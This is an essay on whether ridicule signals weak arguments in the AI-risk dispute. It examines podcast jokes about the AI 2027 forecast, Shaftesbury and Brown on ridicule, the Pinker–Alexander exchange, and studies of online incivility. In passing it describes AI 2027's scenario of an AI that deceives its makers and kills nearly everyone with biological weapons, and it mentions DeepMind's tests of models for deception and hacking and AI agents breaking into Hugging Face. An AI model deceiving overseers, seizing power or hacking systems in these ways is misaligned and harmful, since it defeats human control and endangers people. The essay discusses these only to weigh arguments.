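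One joke that contained an argument was about politics. In the scenario, 10,000 people march against AI in Washington as it begins to take jobs. Hanna, who studies protest, said that people protest about jobs and the economy, not about a technology in isolation. Bender laughed at the idea that 10,000 was a lot, and Hanna recalled that protests against the Iraq War had brought 300,000 people to the city. A listener added that the word "union" never appears in the scenario. These remarks bear on the forecast because the disaster depends on a small committee being free to decide, and it is less likely if strikes or mass protests could have stopped OpenBrain. The authors could reply that events move too fast for a movement to form, and a novice could then ask how fast social movements have formed in the past.

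Hanna, one of the hosts, mocked a note about Agent-5 without giving a reason. The note says Agent-5 is willing to colonize space a few years late because the delay "only shaves off a tiny sliver of the light cone". Hanna said the light cone reminded her of the photograph of Donald Trump touching a glowing orb with the leaders of Saudi Arabia and Egypt, and called the passage "absolute fever dream stuff". Someone who had never heard of a light cone would conclude that the authors had made the term up.

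### Shaftesbury's test

Philosophers argued over whether ridicule can test ideas long before the disputes over AI risk. In *Sensus Communis* (1709), Anthony Ashley Cooper, the third Earl of Shaftesbury, wrote that truth "may bear all Lights" and that ridicule is one of the main lights for examining a thing. He had already asked, in a passage reprinted in Liberty Fund's *Shaftesbury on the True Test of Bravery*, why people are "so afraid to stand the Test of Ridicule". If they answered that their subject was too grave for jokes, he wanted to find out first whether it was really grave or only seemed so to them.

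Shaftesbury thought that a solemn manner protects bad arguments, which may collapse when people discuss them in good humor. He also thought it unfair to laugh at other people's opinions while forbidding jokes about one's own. But he set two limits on ridicule. He took the first from the ancient Greek orator Gorgias, by way of Aristotle: a subject that can't bear joking is suspicious, but a joke that can't bear serious examination is "false Wit". The second was that nobody should laugh at the public to its face. He was defending "the Liberty of the Club", meaning the freedom of friends who know each other well.

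The clergyman John Brown published the best-known reply, *Essays on the Characteristics*, in 1751. He shared Shaftesbury's love of free inquiry and taste for good humor, but he objected that people had always used ridicule to disgrace claims they already knew to be false, whereas Shaftesbury wanted to use it to discover truths they didn't yet know. Brown thought this impossible because contempt, like fear or joy, responds to what a person imagines, and an inaccurate picture produces as much of it as an accurate one. Only reason can compare the picture with the thing itself. A clever enough description can make anything look absurd, so reason has to decide what is absurd before anyone is entitled to laugh.

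Brown also complained that wits are hard to answer. He compared them to hussars, light cavalry who do great damage in sudden attacks and then slip away, so that a plodding reasoner has "not only to conquer his Enemy, but to find him". Anyone defending *AI 2027* would have the same trouble finding the podcast's objections, which are scattered through an hour of talk about Shakespeare, wrestling and fan fiction.

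Shaftesbury and Brown disagree less than they seem to. If truth can bear ridicule, then a claim that fails the test is false. Laughter alone can't count as failure, because people once laughed at the claim that the Earth moves. Shaftesbury required that the joke also survive serious examination, so reason makes the final decision, as Brown wanted. Shaftesbury can still say that the joke came first and showed people what to examine. For example, a reader might finish *AI 2027* without noticing that unions are missing from it, and the listener's joke points this out.

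### Examining the jokes

The orb joke fails Shaftesbury's test. A light cone is a standard idea in physics, the part of space and time that a signal sent from here and now could reach. Because the universe is expanding, distant galaxies are moving out of reach, so an AI that started colonizing space late could reach slightly fewer of them. Bender told listeners that the light cone was a longtermist idea about the region humanity inhabits, which grows as the population does. Brown was right in this case, since the audience was laughing at an inaccurate picture.

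Bender's next joke about the same passage is better. She was amused that the forecasters had imagined a mind far beyond their own and "of course" it had come to their own conclusions about space. This is a real objection, because a forecast in which an alien intelligence shares the forecasters' opinions may only reflect those opinions. Proponents can answer with instrumental convergence, since more matter and energy would help with almost any goal. That explains why Agent-5 might seek other galaxies if it had a large enough goal, but the forecasters still need to show that training would give it one.

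The scenario listed self-driving cars on city streets among existing technologies. Bender disagreed, saying that people in Mexico monitored such cars remotely and that the cars "get confused if you put an orange cone on their hood". In November 2026, *Fortune* reported that California had barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways after several entered a construction closure, which partly supported her joke. But the cars were also giving more than half a million rides a week on city streets, which supported the scenario's claim.

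The podcast does not meet Shaftesbury's condition about company. The original group chat was much like his club, but the podcast is public and the people it mocks are usually absent. Shaftesbury valued conversation because each person gets a turn to answer, and he thought a minute or two of question and reply did more for reason than hours of speeches. Bender and Hanna mostly talk to guests and listeners who agree with them, so a weak joke can go unchallenged.

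Their criticism has sometimes produced a reply anyway. Hanna told Hendrix that the lead author on the "sparks" paper on general intelligence got in touch after they attacked it for citing a 1994 letter that defended claims about race and IQ. He removed the citation. Bender doubted that the show deserved the credit, because she had also complained on Twitter. Unlike a remark about orbs, either complaint pointed to a specific fault that he could check and correct.

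### A short argument or a stare

Some jokes are arguments in miniature. A reductio ad absurdum refutes a claim by showing that it leads to an absurd conclusion, and a comedian can leave out all but the conclusion. Bender and the computer scientist Ali Alkhatib provided a good example in *About That 'Dangerous Capabilities' Fanfiction* (2024), an episode recorded without Hanna. They were reading a paper by Google DeepMind, which had tested its Gemini models for skills such as deception and hacking, found no strong dangerous abilities, and reported early warning signs. Alkhatib said this was like asking a friend whether her chair had woken up and started eating her, then telling her to keep an eye on it. Written out in full, the joke is an argument:

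1. Suppose that looking for a danger and not finding it makes people safer, however far-fetched the danger is.
2. Then asking a friend whether her chair has come alive makes her safer.
3. It doesn't, so the supposition is false.

The argument is valid, but DeepMind doesn't need the supposition, only the weaker claim that testing is worthwhile when there is some reason to expect an ability to appear. Language models, unlike chairs, were improving every year, so there was some reason to test them. Two years later OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, and hacking was one of the things DeepMind had been testing for. The joke was still useful because it contained an argument, so a listener could find the step that failed.

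Alkhatib made another kind of joke about the eight professional forecasters whom DeepMind had paid to predict future results on its tests. He asked whether James Cameron, the director of *The Terminator*, was one of them. The joke shows only that Alkhatib didn't take the forecasts seriously, and it doesn't draw an absurd conclusion from anything DeepMind claimed. Bender did give a reason for doubting the forecasters, saying they couldn't possibly know the answers. DeepMind could reply that it had chosen them for their record in earlier forecasting competitions.

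The philosopher David Lewis called this kind of response an "incredulous stare". He held that every possible world is as real as our own, and he complained that people met the theory with a stare more often than with an argument. He accepted that a clash with common sense counted against his theory, but not that it refuted it. A stare is hard to answer because it makes no claim beyond the starer's disbelief. A listener can check whether a joke is a stare by trying to write it out as an argument, as above. This works for the chair joke, which takes three lines, but not for the James Cameron joke, which contains no argument.

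Disbelief about a matter of fact can be checked. In *Bernie Goes Down the X-Risk Rabbithole* (2026), Bender, Hanna and the policy researcher Nathalie Maréchal mocked a panel on AI risk that Senator Bernie Sanders had hosted. One panelist, David Krueger, said that the leading companies were using AI to write almost all of their code. Hanna called this "bullshit" and asked for evidence. That October, Google DeepMind reported that AI wrote most of its production code, though a person still had to steer or contribute to about 88 percent of the changes. Krueger was closer to the truth than Hanna, but her request for evidence was reasonable.

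The reason given with a jeer can still be wrong. DeepMind had reported that chatbots slightly increased how much people gave to charity. Alkhatib objected that the 95 percent confidence intervals, the ranges that probably contain the true averages, overlapped, so nobody could say with statistical confidence that the averages differed. "This is stats 101," he said. Drawing that conclusion from overlap alone is a common mistake. Suppose one group gives £3 on average and another gives £6, each with a standard error of £1. The intervals overlap, running from about £1.04 to £4.96 and from £4.04 to £7.96. But the £3 difference has a standard error of √(1² + 1²), or about £1.41, so it is about 2.1 standard errors, more than the 1.96 needed for significance at the usual level. Alkhatib may have been right about DeepMind's results, since a large overlap can mean that there is no significant difference,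 but overlap alone doesn't show it.

### When proponents joke

AI risk proponents also use satire, as in *AI 2027*. The blogger Scott Alexander rewrote the scenario to make it engaging, and his co-authors credit him with the fun parts. In the bad ending, after the AI has killed nearly everyone, it breeds human-like creatures that are to humans "what corgis are to wolves". They sit in office-like settings all day, looking at reports and "excitedly approving of everything".

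The passage seems to target the hope that an AI trained to win people's approval will therefore look after them. Like the chair joke, it is a short reductio. If approval were all that mattered, a world full of creatures bred to approve would be a triumph. Since that world would be a horror, rewarding a machine for approval is not the same as making it care about people. The argument holds up as a point about what to reward. But it doesn't show that a real AI will have a drive for approval or the power to act on it, and Bender, who thinks that language models have no drives at all, can accept the argument without worrying. Hanna read the passage aloud on the podcast and dismissed it as "some bullshit" without answering the argument.

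A footnote in the same ending is worse satire. The AI's robots scan the brains of the dead and store copies, and according to the footnote, "arguably this means only a few people actually died". This could be a grim joke about people who hope to live on as software, or the sincere opinion of someone who shares that hope. Shaftesbury called wit mean and dull when it leaves even a sensible friend unsure what the speaker really thinks.

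Max Tegmark made a simpler joke at Sanders's event. He said that anyone who wants to know what happens when machines become smarter than people should go to the Washington zoo and ask who is in the cages. He added that he had done "this experiment" with his three-year-old son. "That is not an experiment!" Maréchal replied, and she was right, because a trip to the zoo tests nothing. When Bender complained that Tegmark was blowing into his microphone, Maréchal made a joke that offered no argument, blaming the amount of "hot air".

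Bender had a better answer to Tegmark, which was that many viruses and bacteria can kill people, so being the most intelligent species doesn't guarantee safety. This refutes the idea that the most intelligent creature always wins, but Tegmark's warning requires only that much greater intelligence can be enough to take control. Germs that kill without any intelligence are no evidence against that. His zoo example is weak evidence for it, because it is a single case and people didn't build or train the wolves.

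## The exchange between Steven Pinker and Scott Alexander

Bender and Hanna refused to debate the forecasters behind *AI 2027*. The Harvard psychologist Steven Pinker, another skeptic, also refused to debate one of them, the blogger Scott Alexander, but answered him in an open letter and a long essay. Alexander also published an open letter, and all three pieces appeared between September and November 2026. Both men mix scorn with detailed argument, and they had disagreed about AI for years before either took offense.

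### The argument over scaling

In June 2022 researchers and writers were arguing about whether scaling, the practice of making language models larger and training them on more text, could produce a successor to GPT-3 that did all the intellectual work people do. Gary Marcus had found simple questions that GPT-2 and GPT-3 got wrong, such as how many trophies are on a table after someone puts down two and then adds another. In a series of emails, Pinker, Marcus, the computer scientist Ernest Davis and the writer Douglas Hofstadter were more impressed by the models' blunders, while Alexander and Scott Aaronson were more impressed by their abilities. Hofstadter nevertheless said he was terrified of how powerful such systems might become.

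Pinker then wrote an essay, which Aaronson published on his blog with his own response and Pinker's reply. Pinker mocked people for imagining that "an intelligent tool will develop an alpha-male lust for domination". The joke contains an argument that some male animals evolved a drive to dominate because it helped them reproduce, and that a program without that history has no obvious reason to share the drive, however clever it is. Readers on a forum complained that Pinker had ignored instrumental convergence, which would give a machine a reason to seek power without any such drive. One recalled that the computer scientist Stuart Russell had already explained the idea to him on a podcast. Another asked whether anyone could quote a specific mistake by Pinker.

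Pinker was harsher the next year, in an email discussion published by the writer Richard Hanania. In *pinker on alignment and intelligence*, Hanania counts him among the smartest "anti-doomers" alive. Marginal Revolution's *Steven Pinker on existential risk* reprinted one paragraph, which the blogger found harsh but close to his own view. There Pinker wrote that people who fear an AI catastrophe share a "bad epistemic habit" with parts of the rationalist and effective altruist communities. They start with a couple of assumptions and add "one dubious assumption after another" until their reasoning departs from experience and plausibility. He called this an occupational hazard of a community that "distinguishes itself by raw brainpower".

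Readers can check part of this argument with arithmetic. Suppose a catastrophe requires six things to happen, each with an 80 percent chance once the earlier ones have happened. The chance of all six is 0.8^6, or about 26 percent. If each has a 50 percent chance, the total falls to about 1.6 percent. Long chains of assumptions therefore warrant suspicion. But 26 percent is close to Alexander's estimate of the chance that AI will wipe out humanity, so even a chain of six uncertain steps can leave a large risk. A skeptic needs to say which steps are weak. A proponent can also argue that there are several routes to disaster, which together make it more likely than any single route does.

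### The challenge and the refusal

On September 20, 2026, Alexander, annoyed by some of Pinker's social media posts, wrote on X that Pinker had "done enough calling us paranoid and preposterous" and offered to debate him in public "anywhere, anytime". Pinker replied six days later in *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander* (Pinker, 2026). He compared the offer to a challenge to a duel and said he would fire his pistol into the ground.

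Pinker called formal debates "a spectator sport, not an epistemic tool" because they reduce a complicated issue to two sides, reward clever put-downs, and have outcomes that depend on who is in the audience. He had taken part in only one, in which Malcolm Gladwell opened by calling his hair effeminate. Pinker's side won, but he didn't think anyone had learned much. Alexander had proposed betting on the outcome of a debate, and Pinker replied that people should bet on verifiable predictions, not on which speaker persuades an audience.

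These are good reasons, and they fit Goldman's warning that skill in debate is not the same as knowledge. Written replies also suit novices better, because they can compare each claim with the answer to it at their own pace. In *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, published on October 6, Alexander (2026) agrees that debates are bad for finding the truth but says that this was never his purpose. He says he suggested one because California law forbids challenging anyone to a duel. He considered Pinker's public writing on AI "dishonorable", and wanted to read Pinker's words back to him on a stage, ask "Really? *Really?*" after each sentence and watch him squirm.

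Much of this is comic exaggeration. Alexander also apologized for the podcasters and debating societies who had begun pestering Pinker about the challenge, and he praised Pinker's letter as reasonable and charitable. But the accusation of dishonor was serious. He promised to answer Pinker's four main arguments before "directly impugning your honor", so a reader who cares only about AI can read the replies and skip the rest.

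Pinker responded seven weeks later with *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (2026). He used Alexander's taunt, "Really? Really?", as the heading of the first section.

### Attacking an idea and attacking a person

Alexander complained mainly about how Pinker treated people. In a second post, which Pinker quotes in his letter, he accused Pinker of saying, "or to boost other people saying", that people fear AI only because they are male, that nobody can trust them because they live "unconventional lifestyles", and that everyone should laugh them out of the room. Pinker apologized for any offense he had given by accident and said he admired Alexander immensely. He denied ever calling him "paranoid" or a "weird moron". But he stood by his claim that most "doomer scenarios" are preposterous, and said that rationalists should not confuse an attack on an idea with an attack on a person.

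The distinction is sound, and a rough test is whether the target could escape the criticism by changing their mind. Pinker's first example of a preposterous scenario is the paperclip maximizer, an imaginary machine that consumes human bodies as raw material because its only goal is to make paperclips. Someone who believes in the scenario can give it up, or can defend it by explaining that the story is deliberately absurd, to show that even a harmless goal could be dangerous in a very powerful machine. A man whose critics say he is afraid because he is male has neither option, since he would still be male if he stopped worrying, and no argument about machines would answer the charge. Calling a scenario preposterous is fairer, though the word alone gives a novice no reason to reject the scenario.

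Most of the items on Alexander's list concern people, so Pinker's distinction doesn't excuse them. According to Alexander's summary, Pinker's defense is that he made no personal attacks and had mainly contributed reasonable arguments about why AI might not be so dangerous. The dispute is hard to judge because Alexander's phrase "to say, or to boost" covers both Pinker's own words and words he shared. People often share an article for its main argument without agreeing with every gibe in it. But a famous professor who shares a gibe about lifestyles gives it a much larger audience, and it is fair to ask whether he agrees with it. To decide who is right on this point, a reader would need to look at each post and separate what Pinker wrote from what he shared.

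The remark about men also shows how easily an argument about machines can become an attack on people. In 2022 Pinker suggested that people were imagining a male drive for dominance in software. A proponent can answer by explaining why a system without that drive might still seek power. The version in Alexander's list, that proponents are afraid *because they are male*, doesn't address how the software would behave. It is also false as a generalization, since Ajeya Cotra, who was alarmed by the attack on Hugging Face, is a woman.

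Pinker's 2023 paragraph is a borderline case. It named nobody, so it is consistent with his statement that he had never criticized Alexander. But it accused parts of the rationalist community of reasoning badly, and Alexander is one of its best-known writers, so he could reasonably feel that it included him. The accusation is still more useful than one about lifestyles, because bad reasoning makes people less likely to be right, and a novice can look for long chains of assumptions in their writing.

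In his essay "Rule Thinkers In, Not Out", Alexander responded to people who said they had "lost all respect" for Pinker because of his opinions on AI. In the passage reproduced on a page of quotations titled *Steven Pinker*, he replied that respect was the wrong thing to think about. He described Pinker as a "black box" that produced ideas for them to evaluate, not their father or youth pastor. If half the ideas were false, they could reject those and move on. Alexander later called Pinker dishonorable, but this did not contradict his advice, because one can follow it and still object to how Pinker treats people. For a novice who wants to know whether AI is dangerous, though, the earlier advice is more helpful than the later accusation.

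### Is intelligence a single quantity?

The first of the four arguments in Pinker's letter was about the nature of intelligence. He said doomer scenarios treat it as an amount of power that rises from animals through dull and smart humans to AI, and finally to a superintelligence that knows everything. In his view, any intelligent system is a mechanism that solves some problems well and others badly, and is limited to what it can learn about the world by observation and experiment.

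Alexander replied that he needed no special theory of intelligence. He said that GPT-6 is more intelligent than GPT-3 in the ordinary sense of the word, that GPT-9 will be more intelligent than GPT-6, and that at some point the models will be more intelligent than people. He had not claimed that any machine would know everything, so that part of Pinker's description didn't apply to his argument.

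An invented example shows where they disagree. The table gives scores out of 100 on three skills.

| Skill | Older model | Newer model | Human expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing software | 20 | 95 | 80 |
| Translating | 50 | 95 | 85 |
| Running a laboratory experiment | 0 | 10 | 80 |

The newer model beats the older one in every row, so it makes sense to call it more intelligent even if intelligence isn't a single quantity. That supports Alexander's comparison of GPT-6 with GPT-3. In the comparison with the human expert, each side wins some rows, so an overall score would depend on how much each skill counts. Robbins (2026) asks the right question, "Smarter at what?", in *Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl*, a satire that awards points to both men in the voice of the novelist Ayn Rand.

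Alexander gave another argument that the rows rise together. People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, and psychologists call the general factor that statistically accounts for this pattern *g*. Alexander pointed out that Pinker himself had written about it. Researchers have since reported similar patterns in rats, primates and birds. Alexander said that AI models show a similar pattern too, because the models that translate best also write the best sonnets and make the best political forecasts, often without specific training in these skills.

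This is good evidence against the idea that each AI skill has to be built separately. It is weaker evidence about how far the skills will rise. Newer cars, for example, tend to be faster, safer and more economical, so one could calculate a general factor of car quality. That factor would reflect decades of better engineering, but it wouldn't suggest that cars will eventually fly. Later AI models likewise had more computing power and better training, which could improve many skills at once and still leave some far behind.

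Pinker held the same view in November. According to Robbins, he again described intelligence as a mechanism, not an elixir, and "Rand" gave him a point for it, then took half back because he had needed fifty pages. Pinker returned to the subject four days after the essay appeared. In *AI Doomsday Predictions Don't Add Up*, Shermer (2026) introduces a podcast interview with him by asking what "superintelligence" means and whether greater intelligence brings a desire for power.

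The two men could make progress by discussing particular skills. A machine could be dangerous without being better than people at everything, as long as it had the skills a given catastrophe requires. In *AI 2027* the machine kills people with biological weapons. Pinker's point about experiments matters here because nobody can learn everything about how a new virus spreads by thinking. Proponents of the scenario can reply that a machine might hire people or direct robots to run the experiments. A novice could then ask a biologist how many experiments such a weapon would take and whether anyone would notice them.

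### Who was right about scaling

Alexander accused Pinker of repeatedly expecting AI to stop improving, and cited statements from 2019, 2022 and 2023. According to Alexander, Pinker guessed in 2022 that larger models would keep making mistakes like the one about the trophies. In 2023 Pinker told the *Harvard Gazette* that he doubted AI would "improve exponentially", and noted that models at the time could not work out that someone who was alive in the morning and the evening was also alive in the afternoon.

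Alexander had predicted in 2022 that GPT-4, GPT-5 and their successors would stop making such mistakes and become smarter. GPT-4 could add the trophies, and by the time he wrote his letter an unreleased OpenAI model had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the flow of fluids. He was clearly right about what the models would do, but less clearly right about why, since companies also added other kinds of training as they made the models larger. Someone who said in 2022 that size alone would not be enough could still defend that opinion, but not the prediction that the blunders would persist.

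Pinker's doubt about exponential improvement was wrong by one measure. Growth is exponential when a quantity keeps doubling in the same length of time. METR, an organization that tests AI models, reported in November 2026 that the length of the software tasks that models can complete with a 50% success rate was doubling about every 3.6 months. Even so, Pinker's remark doesn't by itself show that he expected progress to stop, because someone can doubt that improvement will be exponential and still expect a lot of it.

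How much these errors should lower a novice's trust in Pinker's forecasts depends partly on whether they are independent. If a good forecaster gets such questions right 80 percent of the time and a poor one 50 percent, one wrong prediction multiplies the odds that Pinker is a good forecaster by 0.2/0.5, or 0.4. Three independent mistakes would multiply them by 0.4^3, or about 0.06. Pinker's three statements largely express one belief, so they should count for less than three separate mistakes. They count for more than one because each time he had seen a better model and had a chance to change his mind. His failure to do so is the evidence for Alexander's description of him as "stubborn".

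Past growth also can't settle what happens next. Alexander grants that AI's improvement will eventually level off, and argues that nobody has a compelling reason to put the ceiling at any particular point, including just below human ability. A standard growth curve shows why the ceiling is hard to find. Let ability start at 1, roughly double each year at first, and level off at a ceiling L:

ability after t years = L / (1 + (L − 1) × 2^(−t))

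After three years, ability is about 7.5 if the ceiling is 100 and about 7.9 if it is 1,000, a difference few tests could detect. After ten years, the figures are about 91 and 506. Early measurements alone are therefore little help in predicting where growth will end.

This supports Alexander against anyone who is sure that AI is about to stop improving. It gives less support to his claim that the models will surpass people, because the same early measurements can't show that the limit on AI's abilities is high. He needs other evidence for that, such as the fields in which models have already done what no person could. Pinker could name an ability he expects AI to still lack in two years, which would be the kind of verifiable prediction he recommended betting on.

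### The odds of extinction

Pinker opened his November essay with the passage from *AI 2027* in which the AI releases biological weapons and drones "mop up" the survivors. He reported that Alexander had estimated the chance of extinction from AI to be between one in five and one in three, and remarked that this was more likely than Marco Rubio winning the 2028 Republican nomination. The comparison makes the estimate sound silly, but it gives no reason to think the estimate is too high. Rubio's chances have nothing to do with AI, and many serious dangers are more likely than his nomination.

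Pinker also wrote that Alexander had given no date for the disaster, but that the forecasters' single most likely year had been 2027, "about six weeks from now", with median dates somewhat later. A reader could easily take this to mean that Alexander expected everyone to die in 2027. In the scenario, AI overtakes human researchers in 2027 but does not kill people until mid-2030, a date given in the passage at the top of Pinker's essay. If everyone is still alive at the end of 2027, that will be no evidence against the scenario's account of extinction, though the forecasters will have been wrong about the timing if AI has not overtaken human researchers by then.

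Robbins quotes a better joke of Pinker's, that such estimates are "moods with decimal points". Alexander's estimate, which she gives as 25 to 30 percent, is a rough range, but the complaint is still fair, as it was when Bender and Hanna mocked P(doom). Even so, a rough number is more informative than a word like "possible", because a critic can ask what would have to be true for the chance to be 25 percent and say which of those things they doubt. Pinker's complaint about long chains of assumptions also depends on numbers of this sort, because without them nobody can say how unlikely the whole chain is.

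According to Robbins, Pinker also argued that AI depends on chips and electricity that people produce, so an AI that destroyed people would destroy itself. Alexander expected people to hand control of that production to AI. In the scenario, the machine covers the prairies and icecaps with factories and solar panels before it attacks anyone. AI's dependence on people does protect them while it lasts. The two men therefore disagree mainly about whether companies and governments would let machines run the factories and power stations, a question a novice can follow without knowing how a neural network works. "Rand" gave Pinker the point because she thought Alexander had a low view of human nature, but that is a criticism of Alexander and doesn't show that people would keep control.

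The angriest disagreement that Robbins describes was about whether AI can suffer. Pinker called concern for the suffering of machines "depraved". Alexander compared those who dismiss it to surgeons who once operated on infants without anesthetic, and cited a "pain vector", a pattern in a model's internal activity that corresponds to pain. His comparison is insulting, but it contains the argument that experts have been confident and wrong about pain before. The argument is weaker for AI because infants have nervous systems like those of adults, while a language model could acquire a pattern for pain just by training on text about it. Pinker was presumably criticizing a set of priorities and not Alexander himself. But calling a moral concern depraved comes much closer to a personal attack than calling a forecast preposterous does, because people tend to regard their moral concerns as part of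 their character.

### Both men's moves compared

Each man made all four kinds of move described at the start.

| Move | Pinker | Alexander |
|---|---|---|
| Insult alone | Rationalists and effective altruists "jumped the shark" | He would enjoy watching Pinker "squirm" |
| Insult with a reason | AI fears come from a "theater of the imagination", because they pile one doubtful assumption on another | Pinker is "just being stubborn", because he kept his view as the models improved |
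| Reason alone | An intelligent system solves some problems well and others badly | Nobody knows where AI's improvement will level off |
| Relevant personal remark | The community has a bad habit of reasoning | Pinker's forecasts about scaling failed |

By Robbins's account, Pinker and Alexander both think AI is dangerous and want governments to regulate it, and neither wants to ban it now. Pinker's proposals include making companies pay for the harm they cause. Alexander wants limits on computing power, and would favor a permanent ban on minds smarter than people if research can't make them safe. Someone who read only the insults would miss this agreement, and would probably think that Pinker found the whole subject ridiculous and that Alexander had lost his temper. Robbins complains that the public sees "a frightened man and a calm man" and has little idea what they are quarreling about.

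Someone who read only the arguments would find several questions to investigate, such as which skills a dangerous machine would need and who will control its electricity, but would learn less about whom to trust. They would still see Pinker's record on scaling, because Alexander used it in his argument. But they wouldn't know that Alexander had accused Pinker of spreading personal attacks, which is relevant under Anderson's criteria. A novice should be slower to accept Pinker's descriptions of what the people he criticized believe if he did repeatedly misrepresent them, and slower to accept Alexander's description of Pinker if he didn't.

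## Does ridicule indicate a weak argument?

Pinker and Alexander mocked each other and also argued at length. Many people still take mockery as a sign that a speaker has nothing better to offer. Habernal, Wachsmuth and colleagues (2018), in *Before Name-calling*, a study of personal attacks in online debate, call it a popular belief that people start attacking when they run out of arguments. Written out, the inference is:

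1. People who have good arguments use them.
2. This person used ridicule.
3. So this person probably lacks good arguments.

### Testing the inference

Ridicule would indicate a weak argument only if people used it instead of arguing, but many people do both. In *Sex, AI, and the Apocalypse*, Duncan (2026) mocks the rationalists with chapter titles such as "The prophet" and "Yudkowsky's Apostles". He also argues that the community's history, which he says includes abusive experiments and race science, matters now that its alumni want the public to trust them on AI.

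People with good arguments also sometimes keep quiet. In 1926 geologists met in New York to discuss the German meteorologist Alfred Wegener's theory that the continents drift. NASA Earth Observatory's *Alfred Wegener (1880-1930)* describes many of the speakers as insultingly sarcastic. Wegener had assembled a good deal of evidence and published his case years before, but at the meeting he said little and sat smoking. Anyone who judged by his performance that day would have thought he had no case.

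It isn't always clear whether someone has used ridicule. *Incivility Does Not Exist*, a study of attacks by political candidates, found that people judged an attack more uncivil when the researchers had described the candidate as aggressive, and when the campaign was already nasty. A proponent who has heard that Emily Bender is scornful may therefore hear scorn in an ordinary question from her. Labels can also be ambiguous. The Information's headline *What Anthropic Doomsayer Jacob Coxon Saw* uses a mocking word for Coxon but is about what he observed at work, so readers could reasonably disagree about whether it makes fun of him.

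Even if every step holds, the inference is about the quality of the speaker's arguments, not whether their claim is true, because people can have poor arguments for a true claim.

### Other reasons for mockery

People mock claims they think are too silly to spend an hour on. A physicist who receives a design for a perpetual motion machine doesn't usually look for the faulty part. Bender and Hanna began their podcast partly because rebutting a very long blog post line by line seemed exhausting. Such mockery shows what the speaker thinks of the claim, but the speaker may be wrong.

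On Change My View, a forum where users post an opinion and invite others to change it, personal attacks seem to come more from anger at an opinion than from finding it stupid. Habernal and colleagues had people rate 1,800 opening posts for how controversial and how reasonable they were. Posts that had drawn personal attacks were rated more controversial than posts where someone had persuaded the author, but the two groups differed little in how reasonable they seemed.

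Fatigue is another explanation for ridicule. Alexander told Pinker, "I have had a surprising amount of trouble conveying this argument to you," and the two had been disagreeing about it since 2022. His scorn came after he had given his reasons more than once, so it would be odd to take it as a sign that he had none. A newcomer who reads only the latest exchange would miss his earlier, more patient explanations. *Beyond Incivility*, Rossini's study of political comments in Brazil, also cites some evidence that people who often discuss politics online come to see rudeness as normal.

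Social media also gives people a reason to attack opponents. Rathje, Van Bavel and van der Linden (2021), in *Out-group animosity drives engagement on social media*, analyzed 2,730,215 Facebook and Twitter posts by American news organizations and members of Congress. They counted words that referred to the other political side, such as the names of its politicians, and adjusted for factors such as an account's follower count. Each such word was associated with about 67 percent higher odds that people would share the post. The increase was only about 14 percent for a word expressing negative emotion, and words about the author's own side made no clear difference. On the Facebook pages of liberal news outlets, each word about conservatives was also associated with nearly three times the expected number of "haha" reactions. For conservative outlets, each word about liberals was associated with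 about two and a half times as many.

The study has limits as evidence about ridicule. Rathje and colleagues counted mentions of opponents whether or not they were insulting, so a plain announcement that the House had impeached Trump counted as much as a joke about him. Their results are correlations, and American party politics around 2020 may differ from the dispute over AI. *Ingroup solidarity drives social media engagement after political crises*, a newer study, used posts from 2024 and again found that hostility to the other side was ordinarily the best predictor of engagement. The exception came just after the attempt to assassinate Trump and after Biden ended his campaign, when expressions of solidarity with one's own side predicted engagement much better than before.

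If people who follow the AI dispute behave similarly, someone with both a careful argument and a good joke about Coxon will reach more people with the joke. The potential audience was large. The blogger paddo (2026) reports in *I Agree With Jacob* that Coxon's resignation thread had 169 million views within five days, 28 times as many as the safety researcher Jan Leike's announcement that he was leaving OpenAI.

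People can also use mockery to rally their own side. Rains et al. (2017) studied arguments in the comments on a local newspaper's website, where commenters couldn't see each other. They treated incivility as partly a way to show group membership, and found that features of the groups present helped predict it. Rossini likewise cites research suggesting that jeering at a common enemy gives people a sense of community. A speaker with this aim has little use for a careful argument, even a good one, because the audience already agrees.

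### Ridicule as a likelihood ratio

These motives affect people with strong arguments as well as people with weak ones, and that is why ridicule reveals so little about which kind a speaker has. Suppose half of all speakers mock their opponents to save time, to win attention or for some other reason that has nothing to do with the quality of their arguments. Suppose also that one in five speakers with weak arguments mocks in order to hide the weakness, and that nobody with strong arguments needs to. Of the other four in five with weak arguments, half mock for the ordinary reasons. In total, then, 20 + 40 = 60 percent of speakers with weak arguments use ridicule, compared with 50 percent of speakers with strong arguments. The likelihood ratio is

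P(ridicule | weak arguments) / P(ridicule | strong arguments) = 60/50 = 1.2

A novice who starts at even odds that the speaker's arguments are weak should move to 1.2 to 1, or about 55 percent, after hearing the ridicule. If no one mocked for ordinary reasons, ridicule in this example would prove that the arguments were weak, because only people hiding weak arguments would use it.

Mockery is stronger evidence of a weak argument when a listener asks the mocker for a reason and doesn't get one. Suppose 40 percent of speakers with weak arguments behave like this, but only 10 percent of speakers with strong ones, since most people who have a good answer will give it when asked. The ratio is 40/10 = 4, so a novice who started at even odds should now think it 80 percent likely that the speaker's arguments are weak. That ratio already includes the original mockery, so the novice shouldn't multiply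 by 1.2 as well.

If silence after mockery counts against a speaker, its absence has to count in the speaker's favor. In the same example, 60 percent of speakers with weak arguments and 90 percent of those with strong ones do not follow mockery with silence. Learning that a speaker belongs to this group should lower the probability that their arguments are weak from 50 to 40 percent.

The figures are invented, and the second ratio depends heavily on who is asking. A famous professor who gets thousands of hostile messages a week will ignore almost all of them. If the chance of silence is 95 percent with weak arguments and 90 percent with strong ones, the ratio is only about 1.06, and the novice's confidence that the arguments are weak should rise from 50 to 51 percent. Silence is stronger evidence when the question comes from a moderator or a well-known colleague, because someone with a strong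 argument would probably answer. The format of the answer matters less. Pinker turned down Alexander's debate but answered him in writing, so his refusal is little evidence of a weak argument.

### Do rude comments argue worse?

Researchers who study online comments have collected data that bear on the invented percentages, though none of them measured exactly the right thing.

"Online and Uncivil?", a 2014 study by Kevin Coe, Kate Kenski and Stephen Rains, examined comments on a newspaper's website for signs of an "unnecessarily disrespectful tone", such as name-calling and vulgar language. Habernal and colleagues report that 19.5 percent of the comments were uncivil. Rudeness was more common under hard news and sports than under stories about health, entertainment or lifestyle. People are unlikely to reason worse about sports than about health, so the subject itself probably makes a difference.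 Arguments about human extinction are therefore likely to contain a good deal of rudeness, whoever has the better case.

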